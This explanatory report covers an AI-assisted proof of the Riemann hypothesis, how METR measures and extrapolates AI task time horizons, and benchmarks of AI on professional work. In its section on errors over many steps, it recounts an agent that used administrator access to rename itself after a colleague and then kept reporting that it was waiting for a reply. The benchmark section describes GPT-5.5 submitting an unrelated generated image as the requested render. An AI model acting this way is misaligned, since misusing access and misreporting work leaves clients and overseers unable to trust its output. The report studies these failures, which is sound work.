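The October results suggest that the model's successes were not limited to minor problems that few people had tried. According to Leech and colleagues, the results include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, that is a success rate of 18%, about twice the overall rate. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many candidates. However, important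 problems are not always hard, and a ranking by AI systems is only a rough guide to importance.

It is unknown how many of Claude's approaches to the Riemann hypothesis failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier, unsuccessful run in August. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published the full logs of the successful work and that the proof contains only the ideas that passed Lean's checks.

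Expert help is a bigger problem for the premise that the AI system did the work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a truly general system would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Fortune (2026) made a similar point about the Jacobian counterexample in July, noting that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. It also reported Kevin Buzzard's view that people might keep a role in mathematics by knowing what to ask.

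Marcus may be right about the Riemann proof, although Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But AI can do new mathematics without a great mathematician or a huge budget. Most of the October results came from a single prompt. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old solved several combinatorial conjectures in November with an AI pipeline she ran from a laptop.

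### From proofs to other testable work

The most important premise is that the methods extend to anything testable. Marcus doubts it because Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, and other fields, such as medicine and business, have nothing similar. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of mathematics, written over several years by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Neuroskeptic explains why such tools matter for long projects. A model working in Lean can prove a small intermediate result, be certain of it, and build on it, whereas a biologist who builds on an intermediate result always runs some risk that the data were misleading.

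Yudkowsky's phrase "definitely test" covers tests that differ greatly in speed and in what they can miss.

| Work | Test | Time for one result | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Proof checker | Seconds to hours | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software repair | Test suite | Minutes | Bugs that no test covers |
| New method for training AI | Train a model and measure its predictions | Hours to months | Whether better predictions make the model more useful |
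| New drug | Clinical trial | Years | Rare or late side effects |

A clinical trial gives a definite result, but no company can run thousands of them to train a model. So the premise is most plausible for work that can be tested quickly and cheaply as well as reliably.

Much of AI engineering meets this standard or comes close. Engineers can immediately measure whether new code runs faster. Measuring whether a new training method produces a better model takes longer, but the result is also a number. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare their models by *log-perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures for 13 of the company's models. From these, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that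 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures don't show how much AI systems contributed to the acceleration, but they show that an important part of AI research has a clear score.

Pachocki's post also gives a reason to think that mathematical ability is not a separate skill. Pachocki thinks most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a vast amount of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If better general prediction led to the mathematics, it should help with other work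 too. But a company still has to harness it, which is much easier for proofs than for legal advice. Also, one company identified the 0.76 threshold in its own models after they had started producing the mathematics.

Häggström notes that AI has also made tremendous advances in software engineering and cybersecurity over the past year, and that all three fields have much in common with AI research. Progress in all three is decent evidence for Yudkowsky's premise, since they use different tools and knowledge. But in each field a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so this progress is little evidence about work that no program can check.

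Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Riemann proof had passed its main checks within about a day, but VentureBeat reports that physicists are still arguing over Chandrasekaran's proposal because no program can check whether it describes the real world.

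### Chess and Go

People have been wrong before about which feats require general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Go seemed to depend more on intuition, but in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and it too could play only one game. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous surprise in that match. Marcus instead compares the proof to Deep Blue, an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else".

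IBM built Deep Blue for chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about tax. The comparison between them overlooks this difference. The version of Claude that found the Jacobian counterexample was an ordinary commercial product, so the question is how well it does other work, which did not arise for Deep Blue.

The proof also needed a much wider range of knowledge than a board game does. Alpöge was astounded by how much mathematics it combined. Kai Williams reports that Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because a solution seems to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. In February, Lauren Williams, an organiser of First Proof, had told Harvard Gazette (2026) that AI was not yet good at creative leaps or at problems far from those already solved. The unit distance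 counterexample came three months later. Still, even distant areas of mathematics have far more in common with each other than with contract negotiation.

The history of games also supports Yudkowsky more than Marcus allows. AlphaGo itself remained a Go program, but DeepMind extended its method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, then combined it with a language model to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean in 2024. Chess and Go still give good reason to doubt that one spectacular feat implies general intelligence, but these examples show that a method can spread between tasks that, like all of these, have exact tests.

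### Work without a test

Kai Williams asks whether the intelligence behind the proof extends far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. Williams suggests that AI models might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A wedding planner has to find out what the couple really want and deal with a caterer who stops answering the phone. The planner also gets only one test of the plan, on the wedding day.

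If Williams's suggestion is right, the proof gives little evidence about whether AI can replace most office workers. Yudkowsky's argument could still hold, as long as building better AI is more like proving theorems than planning weddings. Williams thinks it may be, because proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but adds that "nobody knows for sure". Some parts of AI research, such as deciding which idea deserves an expensive experiment, also have no quick test.

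Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), he thinks the remaining gaps are in specialist know-how, pipelines and experiments. These skills and tasks are a large part of the job in many professions.

Solving an open problem also may not show that an AI can choose good questions. In Häggström (2026), *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, a fellow researcher says that AI cannot be truly creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström dismisses this as moving the goalposts, and hardly any mathematicians meet that standard. But asking a good question is a different ability from answering one, and it may take decades to tell how good a question is.

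### A proof that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the proof on different grounds. They argue that for most of history, mathematicians had to understand the ideas that made a theorem true to prove it, and could then share those ideas for others to build on. Readers could also, at least in principle, check the argument themselves instead of trusting others. Many mathematicians regard formal proofs as an ideal, but a formal proof can pass every check without anyone understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want, and that a proof worth having must be one people can understand and share.

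They may well be right about what mathematicians should value, but a forecaster wants to know whether an AI system helped find a valid argument that no one had found in 167 years. The Lean checks settle that question, whether or not anyone learned something from the argument.

How intelligible a proof is has some bearing on ability. Explaining a proof is skilled work with no quick test, and Claude's written version was a poor explanation. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first announced a length of 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke, and that the real length was about 60,000. The far shorter Lean proof that Sernau and colleagues posted five days later shows that most of the original code was never essential, which weakens the case for taking the proof's length as a sign of brute force.

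### What would make the next solved problem stronger evidence

Some improvements would take an AI company little effort. Before starting, it could publish the list of problems, the budget for each and how much help people may give. Afterwards, it could publish the failures and the logs. It could also repeat a successful run with a competent non-specialist in charge, to find out how much the result depended on the expert. If it used a model already on sale, outsiders could test the same model on ordinary professional work.

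How much a solved problem shows about other abilities depends on the problem. Even a proof of P ≠ NP in Lean would add little to what forecasters know about untestable work, because they already know that AI can produce extraordinary proofs in Lean. A solution would show more if the evidence was messy, the system had to choose its own experiments, and it could not have practiced on thousands of scored attempts. Suppose a general-purpose model, with one prompt and an ordinary research budget, worked out why a promising class of Alzheimer's drugs keeps failing and correctly predicted the results of the next trial. A system that was good only at quickly testable work would be much less likely to do that than to prove another theorem.

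## How task time horizons are measured and extrapolated

Nobody knows how much human work a famous open problem needs until someone has solved it, but evaluators can time skilled people doing routine work. METR uses these times to measure a task's difficulty. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on checkable tasks, mostly software, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

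The "27 hours" refers to how long a person would need, not how long a model can work alone. One of the original study's main authors, in a list of common misreadings for METR, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. When a model succeeds, it usually takes much less time than the person. A model with a horizon of a few minutes could also run unattended for a week without achieving anything.

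### From tasks to a number

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper that first appeared in March 2025 and now includes some later models. They started with 170 tasks from three collections:

- 66 very short steps from a programmer's day, which take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the person has to say which of four files is a shell script.
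- 97 tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, mostly from a collection called HCAST. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.
- Seven problems in machine-learning research engineering from a collection called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

The tiny tasks are there because early models could do little else, and without them the trend could not start in 2019.

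METR then timed people with relevant expertise, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

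Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run programs and see the results. A program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a sliding score, such as how much faster the code ran, the pass mark was roughly the score a skilled person achieved.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Kwa and colleagues assume that the probability of success depends on the logarithm of the task's length:

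p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is ½. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that make the model's record of successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that are very similar, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

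Once the curve is in place, a forecaster can read off the horizon for any success rate. An analysis by METR gives the formula for 80%:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of its odds of success by 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so the natural logarithm of the odds must rise from 0 to 1.39. This requires halving the task length 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 times, which makes the task about one-fifth as long. METR's *β* is the change per unit of the natural logarithm of task length, so the same slope in its formula is 0.6 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.87.

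| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The success rate of a model with a 27-hour horizon falls gradually as tasks get longer. In this example, the model fails one in 20 of the tasks that take a person an hour and completes about one in six of those that take a month. The slope of 0.6 is assumed but realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

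The curve also gives horizons for much higher success rates, but METR's data cannot support them. The lead author, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### From seven months to less than four

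Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 50% horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

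The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. Models were getting better at recovering from mistakes. GPT-4 repeated unsuccessful actions in 12 of its 31 failed attempts, compared with two of 32 for the later model o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, twice as many as GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks.

METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set of tasks, but among models released since 2023 it was about 131 days, or 4.3 months. Some accounts of METR's chart give a doubling time of seven months and others give four because they cover different periods.

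Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and few tasks even in the larger set were hard enough to show its limit. METR responded with the harder suite behind the 27-hour figure, which includes much longer tasks. METR's November report also covers judgement tasks, on which models did worse, but those tasks are not used to estimate the horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a description of the longest tasks as "about a work week", but 27 hours is closer to two-thirds of one.

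The 12-hour and 27-hour figures should not be used to calculate a growth rate, because they come from different sets of tasks and 12 hours was close to the limit of what the old set could measure. Comparing them would suggest that horizons only slightly more than doubled in about nine months, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months implies nearly sixfold growth.

### Extrapolating to a working month

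METR's forecasts often use a horizon of 167 hours, about the number of hours a person works in a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 27) = 2.6 doublings. That would take about nine months at the new rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or about 18 months at the old rate of seven. Counting from METR's November report, a model would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027 at the new rate or June 2028 at the old one. Kwa and colleagues' paper had projected a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

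This forecast is for a 50% success rate. If the slope in the example stayed the same, an 80% horizon of one month would be 4.9 doublings away, which would take about 18 months at the new rate or 35 at the old one. Using the first calculation to predict that employers will hand over month-long projects in September 2027 assumes that they would accept a 50% failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, and there are arguments for both slower and faster growth. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are harder to check. If the faster rate reflects a burst of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it could fade once companies have used up the easy gains from that method. On the other hand, an AI that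 could do anything a person can could handle tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point to produce such an AI.

The forecast is very sensitive to when and how much that happens. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses METR's trend to model when AI will be able to automate coding. METR's main author points out that changing a single parameter in that model can move the date from 2028 to 2050. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and there is little data for estimating it.

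Extrapolation also assumes that month-long tasks differ from day-long tasks only in length. In METR's tasks, a model gets its instructions at the start and works without talking to anyone. Most month-long projects involve colleagues, and often a manager who changes the plan partway through. The same METR author asks whether a three-year horizon would mean the ability to replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or the ability to do that person's job with no supervision. METR had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person, so the original data can't distinguish between these two abilities.

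### Errors that change the level

If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's time horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon would be too early by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the new rate. Many criticisms of the method concern errors of this kind, which matter a lot for estimating what a model can do today but less for forecasting when models will reach a given level.

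The stated uncertainty is already large. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The main author says he "really" has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, and that researchers had guessed the lengths of these tasks more often than they had measured them. The upper end is especially uncertain because when a model passes nearly every task, the results don't show how much harder the tasks could have been before it failed.

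METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of this uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%. But it lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, or almost five hours, to just over seven hours. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench problems, in which a model has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one problem that its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is unusually good at optimisation in general.

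The shape of the curve can make a better record produce a shorter 50% horizon. When METR altered the record of Opus 4.6 so that it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so the fitting procedure can account for an unexpected failure on an easy task only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the gap between the two may be smaller than METR's standard method suggests.

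Errors in the human task times also affect the horizons, and corrections for them point in opposite directions. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many that people happened to do slowly or that researchers overestimated, which raises the best models' horizons. METR tested this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%.

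Excluding failed human attempts, by contrast, may make time horizons too short. In the original study, 272 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and METR left these out when it calculated how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If this correction and METR's 30% reduction are both about right, they nearly cancel out.

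The times also depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as its maintainers, who already knew the code. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the project well might finish it in one and a half to five and a half hours. An employer choosing between a model and an experienced employee for a job should therefore expect the model to be useful for much shorter jobs than its horizon suggests.

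Most of these differences, though large, would change a forecast only modestly. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. At the new rate, that would move the estimated date of reaching a one-month horizon by about four months, less than half the gap between the dates given by the new and old rates.

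### Errors that change the trend

An error changes the doubling time only if it affects short tasks differently from long ones, or old models differently from new ones. ErnestScribbler varied the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But he could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the human times for harder tasks would be too short compared with those for easier ones, the estimates of recent horizons would be too low, and the true trend would be faster than METR's.

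The METR economist Tom Cunningham has pointed out that human times for most of the longer tasks in the original suite were estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. Faisal notes that most human times in the November suite are also estimates. Measuring them would be very expensive. If METR asked two people to complete each of 50 tasks lasting 40 hours, it would need 4,000 hours of skilled work, well over the total for the original study, even if every attempt succeeded.

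Each doubling of task length may not be an equal step for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

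This is a serious objection to using the whole chart since 2019 as a record of steady progress, because part of the earlier growth took little improvement in ability. It does much less to explain the recent speed-up. The o3 model had already passed the flat stretch in 2025, and the doublings since then have been in a range where Fithian found that longer tasks were harder. But difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate all the way to 167 hours, and there could be another flat stretch or a steep one.

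A bigger worry is that the tasks increasingly resemble those companies use for training. When a program can score a METR task, companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. The METR author says it's hard to build gradable tasks that avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, because they would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Companies have increased this kind of training, so the overestimate may be growing rather than constant, which would make horizons grow faster than the ability to do ordinary work.

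METR has some evidence against this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The doubling time was even shorter, at about 70 days, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. Kwa and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the human times for its easier problems are too low.

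These checks are reassuring about tasks somewhat messier than METR's usual ones. But every task in them had an automatic score, so they provide little evidence about work that no program can score. An OpenAI result is harder to reconcile with the method. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not predict how often a model succeeded. Clients presumably pay more for jobs that take longer, so the method would predict less success on higher-priced jobs. The METR author says he still doesn't know why this did not happen.

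People often read much more into the chart than its tasks can support. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it covers mostly software, and horizons in some other kinds of work are far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it misleads even about software and research, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can score. By his calculation, 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and the gap is growing. If he is right, the chart's level and trend are both wrong for the purpose many forecasters have in mind. For this comparison, Naam converted scores from a broader index of benchmarks instead of using METR's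 direct measurements. This adds some error, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to explain the whole gap.

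## Professional work outside software and the demand for reliability

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. In most professions, a person has to judge the work, as when a client decides whether a floor plan is worth paying for or a manager decides whether a report can go out. To test AI on such work, researchers need realistic jobs, finished versions by professionals for comparison, and people who can tell good work from bad. They have built several such tests. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in one test and 4% in another.

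### Two tests of ordinary work

The 74% comes from GDPval, which OpenAI built around the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe its design in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must look up international standards and follow them when preparing a quote from a price list. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare a professional's work with a model's and pick the one they prefer, or call it a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied another 14%.

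The 4% comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects, most of them past jobs that Mazeika and colleagues bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, product designs and architectural plans. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones bring the average to 29 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project counts as automated if the majority finds the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

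The first results, in October 2025, were very poor. Agents delivered empty files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house that looked different from view to view. Scores have since risen quickly.

| Date | Best system | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
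| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise up to July came from better equipment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their work as a demanding client would. But much of the rise came from better models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1. The 2.5% figure is badly out of date as evidence that AI cannot do freelance work, although the best model still fails on most of the projects.

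### Why the scores differ so much

RLI projects take people four times as long as GDPval tasks, but that difference doesn't seem to explain the gap between 74% and 4%. A third test, APEX-Agents, has even shorter tasks than GDPval and much lower scores. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take an expert about two hours, and in February the best model scored 30%. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon would therefore be meaningless for this collection of work.

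The kind of work matters more. RLI favours video, design and 3D models because evaluators have to be able to see or hear a project's result, while the other two tests mostly call for text and office documents, which models handle better. A GDPval task comes with only the files it needs, whereas in APEX-Agents the model has to find them among half-finished projects and other clients' papers. APEX-Agents also used language models to make its tasks harder, so Brand and Burnham are unsure how well those tasks represent ordinary work.

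Grading can change a score just as much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% of the same work. In one project, the client wanted a photorealistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive but unrelated picture. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating 3D software for the same reasons AI workers are.

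Epoch AI found an even larger difference between the share of requirements met and the share of tasks ready to use when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, but that Epoch would have rejected every finished task or sent it back for revision.

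Determining exactly how much each difference contributes to the 70-point gap would require grading the same work under both sets of rules. The type of output and the standard for acceptance probably explain most of the gap. A model can win a GDPval comparison when both versions have faults, but a client can refuse a good-looking design because one required file is missing.

A program can grade some office work without a human judge. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. The agent receives a request like those operations staff get, and a program checks the data it leaves behind, ignoring what it writes about its work. In Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%. Because this work is routine and quick to check, companies can train on similar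 tasks, and scores should rise faster than on work that depends on judgement, such as executive decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on such decisions and found that even the strongest barely passed 50% on the easiest questions and remained far behind qualified people.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long job. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of 50-step jobs, and one who gets 95% right finishes only 8%. Finishing 99 out of 100 such jobs requires an error rate of about one in 5,000 steps.

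Repairing some of the errors changes the result dramatically.

| Success per step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 78% |

A worker who makes five times as many errors but fixes 90% of them leaves half as many errors as a careful one who fixes none. A modest improvement in catching mistakes can also turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

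The assumption of independence is also wrong, because one misunderstanding can cause many errors. An agent might misread the instructions in one job out of ten and get half the steps in that job wrong, but make no errors in the other nine. It would get 95% of all steps right, the same as the agent that finishes 8% of its jobs, but it would finish 90%. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can therefore make an agent look much worse than it is. However, trying again may not help. If the agent failed one job in ten purely by chance, three attempts would all fail only once in a thousand jobs. If it misreads the instructions in the same way every time, all three attempts fail in one job out of ten, and a second copy of the model may well approve the result.

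*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run that shows how one mistake can spread. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

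To find out how typical this is, Wang and colleagues had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together. The error behind the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

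The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, and it cannot show how often agents repair their errors. Most of the runs were also fairly short, and the systems are old by the standards of the field (Microsoft released one of them, Magentic-One, in 2024). But the pattern fits other evidence. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without new information from outside. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge that reads the neglected evidence could have caught many of the errors. The Center for AI Safety similarly found its critic agent especially useful because the working agents overrated their own output.

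### Consistency on easy work

An agent can't fix an error it doesn't notice, so even a low error rate matters when a job requires many correct judgements. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, even the five best models were wrong 2% to 4% of the time on a single try. If a job depended on 20 independent judgements, a model that was right 97% of the time on each would get all of them right only 54% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for most jobs, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. But it explains why an employer might hesitate to rely on a system that is almost always right about simple things.

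Most of the wrong answers in the exam came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests visual perception with 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5 solved nine problems and Claude Fable 5, which led the RLI at the time, solved three.

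Poor vision probably explains many of the failures on the RLI, because a model that cannot reliably see what is in a picture will have trouble checking a floor plan or an animation. But it can't be the whole explanation, since in Anthropic's table GPT-6 Astra scores half as high as Fable 5.2 on the RLI, even though the two models score almost the same on a test of reading charts (71% and 73%).

### From capability to economic effect

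How reliable a system has to be depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a professional 11.5 hours, the RLI median, and checking an AI's version takes one hour. If the professional does the job from scratch whenever the AI fails, trying the AI first saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than 9% of the time. At a 41% success rate, the job takes an average of 7.8 hours, about a third less. The same system would be useless to someone who wanted to send its work to clients unchecked, and it would save little time on a legal opinion that takes almost as long to check as to write.

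In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If the model had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, including the cost of failed projects. Mazeika and colleagues report that the human version cost $633 on average. The AI's actual cost per acceptable result was below $950 because most projects stayed under the limit.

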